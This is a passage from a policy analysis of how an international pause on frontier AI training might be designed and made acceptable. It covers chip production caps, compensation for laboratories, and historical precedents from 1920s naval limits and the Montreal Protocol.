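These ratings are Barnett's judgement, and he works for the institute that published the draft treaty, but the reasoning about models is strong. A leading open model fits into about a terabyte, so anyone can copy it, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. A halt that came after a dangerous model existed would therefore also have to control inference, even on very small groups of chips.

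Company influence is reversible, but its effects may last. If chip makers delayed a chip register by two years but failed to stop it, governments would still have to find the chips sold in the meantime.

### Compute stored up for the restart

Critics of a pause argue that chips would accumulate while it lasted, and that laboratories could train with all of them when it ended. Capabilities that would have arrived gradually might then come within months, leaving researchers less time to find and correct the faults of each new model.

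In Gan's equations, the step from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists takes 18 months without a pause. If laboratories restarted at full speed after a two-year pause, it would take about six and a half months. After a three-year pause, it would take three and a half months.

However, researchers would have had years to study safety. In Gan's simulation, a two-year pause that holds cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 7 per cent, despite the faster restart. This result assumes that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger for both. Otherwise, the chance is still 79 per cent. Most of the new chips would also be serving paying customers, so a laboratory could not switch them all to training immediately.

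Governments could raise the training ceiling in steps, which would spread the jump in training compute over several years. But they would have to keep to the schedule while every laboratory and its suppliers pressed for larger steps. Limiting the stock of chips would be more reliable, because it would restrict the compute available for training.

### A cap on chip production

If the stock stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time in Gan's model would no longer fall. If factories could instead supply no more new compute each month than they did when the halt began, the stock would grow about fourfold in two years, starting from Gan's growth rate, rather than 16-fold. In the simplified version of his calculation, cooperation would then remain possible for more than six years, long enough for Plan A's pause. This assumes that algorithms do not improve and that the leader's own window stays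 at 12 months.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer chips were heading for about twice its current level, Plan A might require tradable permits for makers or a redesign that prevented AI training on the chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

The cap would cost chip makers more than any other term. If only training were halted, Nvidia could replace lost training orders with growing sales for inference, but a cap would limit those too. Even under the milder cap, Nvidia would have to sell fewer chips each year as each chip became faster, and it has ordered supplies for much higher sales. ASML would lose most of its orders for new machines. Chip makers could charge more for scarce chips, as memory makers have done during their shortage, but customers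 would object and governments might not allow it.

The suppliers that could most easily bear a halt on training might therefore become its strongest opponents if it included a cap on chip production. Without a cap, governments would have to pay for better monitoring every year or end the halt early. A five-year halt would probably need a cap, though a six-month pause would not.

Washington and Beijing would also have to divide the permitted chips. If both countries' chip stocks could grow only at the same rate, China would stay far behind in computing power for as long as the cap lasted, just as its own factories were expanding. In Gan's model, that lag gives the United States a long time to respond if China cheats. A larger share for China would make the cap fairer but leave the United States less time to respond.

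## On what terms might suppliers and states accept a halt?

Companies have fought international limits on their products before, and have sometimes come to support them. American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist to work against naval limits in 1927. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont first resisted and then backed a treaty limiting CFCs, one of its best-known products.

### William Shearer at Geneva

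The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and aircraft carriers but not cruisers. Britain, the United States and Japan met in Geneva in June 1927 to extend the limits to smaller warships, but the talks failed in August. Two years later William Shearer, an American lobbyist, sued three shipbuilders for $257,655 in unpaid fees. He said he had spent large sums to "break up" the conference, according to Time's *National Affairs*.

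Senate hearings from September 1929 to January 1930 established that the companies had employed Shearer as a lobbyist in Washington and as an "observer" at Geneva, according to Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982). The press report *Big Navies* says one shipyard president testified that the three companies had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all. This was less than a tenth of one per cent of the value of their cruiser orders. The U.S. Senate's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) found that these orders came to $53.7 million and that a successful conference would have cut them substantially.

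The hearings did not establish that Shearer had caused the conference to fail. He took credit at first, according to Time's *Army & Navy*, but told the senators that he did not claim to have broken it up (*Naval Propagandist*). The Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S. Naval Scandal* (1929) reports that the journalist Drew Pearson testified that Shearer had often been with the naval experts and seemed a real influence against Anglo-American goodwill. American newspapers had also relied heavily on his handouts. Hall considers it impossible to assess how much the press coverage contributed to the breakdown.

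Britain and the United States had a serious disagreement without Shearer. Britain wanted 70 cruisers, many of them small, to protect its trade routes. The United States wanted fewer and larger ships, and a total equal to Britain's. In July the British delegates worked out a compromise with the Japanese, but the head of the Royal Navy objected and the Cabinet would not accept it. Shearer lobbied American opinion, so he can hardly have caused that refusal. The Spectator (1929) found the dispute essentially unchanged two years later. Shearer probably made it harder to win American support for an agreement, but he does not seem to have decided the outcome.

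The scandal helped the next attempt to limit navies. President Herbert Hoover used it to discredit opponents, and he was so pleased with the affair that he wished Britain could find a Shearer too. In September 1929 he pressed his reluctant admirals to accept fewer cruisers, and the three countries agreed on limits in London in 1930.

The comparison with AI fails in two ways. The shipyards' main customer for cruisers was the US government, which could have cut its orders over their objections, while Nvidia and the cloud companies sell mostly to private customers. Shearer also worked in secret, so publicity damaged his cause. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposed a slowdown on television, so his opposition was public without a Senate inquiry.

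### Why DuPont changed sides

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant danger, but meanwhile campaigned against restrictions. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont's position changed.

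DuPont had identified several substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Customers would not pay more while CFCs remained legal, so the company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s.

Regulation could create a market for CFC substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and strict American rules soon looked likely. The environmental group NRDC had already sued the US government to force a decision. Its *Clean Air Warrior*, a participant's account, says this gave the Reagan administration a reason to want a treaty, because rules in the United States alone would have put American companies at a disadvantage. DuPont had been earning little from its main CFCs, and the industry expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. In September 1986 DuPont backed international limits. The Montreal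 Protocol followed a year later and required a 50 per cent cut in production.

Scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole in 1986, so its discovery influenced DuPont mainly by alarming the public and making regulation more likely. DuPont said it had simply followed the science, and it did announce a complete phase-out within a week of much stronger evidence in March 1988. But Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had already decided two years earlier that its future lay in substitutes. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, rules out a change of management as the explanation. The threat of regulation best explains the timing, though the threat would have been much weaker without the ozone hole, and DuPont would probably have kept fighting without substitutes.

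Nvidia has no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. Its nearest alternative to selling chips for training is selling the same chips for inference, probably at lower prices once laboratories have idle machines. DuPont also had many other products, while data centres bring in 93 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that the Montreal Protocol would be a good model even for climate change, because the costs of cutting emissions would fall on a few industries while the benefits would be spread widely. The costs and benefits of a halt would be distributed in the same way.

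Their other finding, that some producers stood to gain more from regulation than others, applies better to AI. This difference made possible what they call coalitions of "the green and the greedy". Companies with a stake in AI also have differing interests. During a halt, hyperscalers with their own inference chips could gain on Nvidia, and memory makers could sell to other customers. DuPont supported the treaty only after American officials assured it that European producers would gain no advantage. American AI suppliers would surely want the same assurance about Chinese suppliers.

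### Keeping existing models in use

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let members go on running existing models. This would do more than any other term to win over hyperscalers, because they would still have a use for their machines. It would also satisfy governments that mainly want AI for hospitals, schools and offices. But it would require inspections to check that data centres permitted to run inference were not also training models.

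The treaty would also leave the chips in place. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that later broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to respond. With the chips still running, that country could begin a forbidden training run almost at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and accept it in order to keep the benefits of AI and make the treaty politically possible.

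Barnett would permit inference during a halt only if existing models are safe enough to run. If a model could greatly speed up AI research or help someone build a biological weapon, inspectors would have to look for forbidden uses or allow only approved models. Governments can therefore offer continued inference more easily before such a model exists, and cloud companies that want to keep their inference business have some reason to prefer an early halt to a late one.

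### Paying for idle computing

Anthropic's largest computing contracts do not list a right to terminate because of a government order. In a halt, a government could pay part of what Anthropic owes or pass a law releasing it from payment. Both terms are inferences from the contracts, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

Anthropic's fixed payments for the next twelve months come to about $70.7 billion, presumably nearly all for computing. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories, spread over several years. Covering Anthropic's payments for that one year would cost the US government 1.8 times as much as those grants, or about 1 per cent of annual federal spending.

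But Anthropic would still have customers. At its recent margins, it keeps about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for marketing, partner fees and the cost of serving customers. The table shows how much of the bill that money would cover.

| Revenue during the year | Available for fixed payments | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $70.7 billion |
| $40.5 billion (half the current rate) | $26.7 billion | $44.0 billion |
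| $81 billion (the current rate) | $53.5 billion | $17.2 billion |
| $107 billion (about a third more) | $70.6 billion | almost nothing |

These figures are rough. The table overstates the shortfall by counting some computing twice, in both the fixed payments and the cost of serving customers. But it also leaves out researchers' salaries and other overheads, which would increase the shortfall. Even so, continuing inference at the current rate would cut the public cost by about three quarters.

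Anthropic could cover $17.2 billion from its own cash, so compensation in the first year would mainly protect its shareholders. Its fixed payments then rise to an average of about $117 billion a year through 2030, which would leave it more than $60 billion short each year if revenue stood still. OpenAI has larger commitments and lower revenue. If it kept the same share of its $50 billion revenue as Anthropic does, it would fall $58 billion to $113 billion short in an average year.

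Compensation would win over laboratories, as well as the neoclouds and lenders that depend on the laboratories' payments. It would do little for Nvidia, which would mostly lose orders that customers had not yet placed. Compensation would also make the halt depend on annual budgets. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, and a legislature that grew tired of paying could end it by refusing the money.

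A law releasing laboratories from their cloud contracts would cost the public nothing directly, but it would shift the loss to cloud companies and their lenders, some of whom could not survive it. A more limited law could cancel orders for machines that nobody has yet bought or installed and leave other payments in force. Laboratories would escape their largest future bills, and cloud companies would not have to spend money on the chips and buildings. Data-centre developers with half-finished sites would still need help.

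### Should the public pay for a foreseeable loss?

Many taxpayers would object to any compensation. More than 1,000 people signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so investors have known for years that governments might restrict training. Anthropic signed some of its largest contracts after its chief executive had called for a slowdown. Its investors would have kept any profits from those contracts, so it seems unfair to ask the public to cover the losses. Promising compensation could also encourage companies to sign more contracts before a halt.

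Governments have paid companies to stop in similar cases. In 2020 Germany agreed to pay two companies €4.35 billion for closing their lignite power stations early, although the danger of climate change had been public knowledge for decades. By contrast, the US Congress taxed the extra profit that companies stood to make from CFCs as production limits made the chemicals scarce and expensive.

The objection is convincing against paying shareholders, who accepted the risk in return for a possible profit, but less so against a loan that stops one laboratory's default from spreading to banks and pension funds. Governments could announce a cut-off date and exclude every contract signed after it. They could also lend a laboratory only what it could not pay from its own cash, in return for a public share of any later profits. Such a loan would still help some investors who knew the risk, but these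 limits would remove most of the reason to sign new contracts in the hope of a rescue.

### A cap on chips, with quotas

Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal for a "Compute Pause Button" includes limits on chip production, and Plan A might use tradable permits for consumer chips. We infer from these ideas that a limit on AI chips could be divided into quotas for each company or country.

A chip designer might find a cap bearable if it took the form of a quota, because scarce chips sell for more. Suppose Nvidia sells 100 chips at $30,000 each and pays $9,000 to have each one made. Its gross profit is $2.1 million. If a quota limits it to 60 chips, it can earn the same profit by charging $44,000 each. Customers might pay that if demand for inference kept growing, but probably not in the first year, when they would have plenty of idle training chips.

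A cap on new chip supply would help companies that already own chips. It would support rental prices, which a halt on training would push down, and keep up the value of the chips that neoclouds have pledged to their lenders. Cloud companies might therefore support a cap that their suppliers opposed. ASML would be among the strongest opponents, because higher chip prices would not make up for its lost machine orders.

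The public would pay through more expensive AI services. Higher chip prices would also make smuggling more profitable. Quotas based on past sales would protect Nvidia from new competitors. Governments could instead auction the quotas and use the proceeds for compensation, but chip designers would then lose much of their reason to accept the cap.

Chip makers would also want time, as DuPont did with CFCs. DuPont preferred 20 to 30 years to replace them, while American regulators wanted ten. Scher and colleagues propose to introduce their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures, and a cap could tighten in the same way. That would let Nvidia use the parts it has already ordered, but every year of delay would add chips that inspectors must track. This growth makes a halt harder to maintain, and a cap is useful because it slows it, so a long phase-in would remove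 much of the cap's value.

### What could persuade states without a frontier laboratory?

Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The Montreal Protocol provides a precedent. Industrialised countries used more than 80 per cent of the world's CFCs, and developing countries argued that they should not have to pay for a problem they had not caused. But developing countries' use was growing fast enough to endanger the treaty if they stayed out. In 1990 the richer countries agreed to create a fund to help them switch away from CFCs. They also promised to make the technology easier to obtain, but refused to force companies to license it.

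A similar offer for AI could be fairly cheap. At the mid-2025 price of $30,000 a chip, giving 1,000 H100s to each of the 46 or so countries with sovereign AI projects would cost about $1.4 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Each country could run about 15 copies of an open model the size of Kimi K3. Having the chips and the model within its borders might satisfy a government that worries about losing access to American models. South Korea would be harder to persuade, since it wants its own companies to train frontier models.

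The gift would carry some risk. A thousand chips could exceed the draft treaty's ceiling in about a month, so inspectors would have to monitor them. A recipient could also remove a model's safeguards, and Anthropic or OpenAI would be unlikely to hand over copies of their best models without payment. Access through foreign data centres would be safer for the supplier, but after the Fable 5 order few governments would trust it completely. The bargain would resemble the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and draw the same complaint that some members keep what others have to give up.

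Scher and colleagues would also restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties succeed when their terms make it worthwhile to join and comply. The Montreal Protocol did this partly by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. A government that wanted chips for inference would have a similar reason to join a halt.

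Nvidia would lose its sales to non-members. It might still support the rule if China joined and Washington then allowed chip sales there, which would reopen a market Huang once valued at $50 billion a year. Without China, conditional supply would be much weaker, because Huawei, once it had chips to spare, could sell to the countries Nvidia had to refuse. Even with China, it would work slowly, since a country with a large stock of chips could go several years without new ones.

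A cap would also reduce the number of chips available to reward members. If production stayed flat, the chips promised to India or the Gulf states would have to come out of another quota, most likely an American or Chinese company's. Negotiators would do better to reserve a share for new members before dividing the rest.

### Military use of existing models

The draft treaty permits inference on existing models and does not limit it to civilians, so armed forces could presumably keep using them. Promising this explicitly would concede almost nothing and would remove any fear that the forces would lose the models they already use.

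Armed forces could also adapt the models to their work, since training a large model on a billion tokens of military documents would use less than 1 per cent of the computing the draft allows for further training. The promise would still not persuade generals who expected the enemy's models to keep improving.

The permission would need conditions to prevent anyone from using it to hide training. The smallest military sites could stay closed to inspectors. At the others, inspectors would count the chips and check how the chips were connected without reading what officers asked the models, much as American and Soviet inspectors counted covered warheads. A military that refused even those checks could keep its existing models but would have to run them on small, separate groups of chips, which would be inconvenient and expensive for an army with hundreds of thousands of users.
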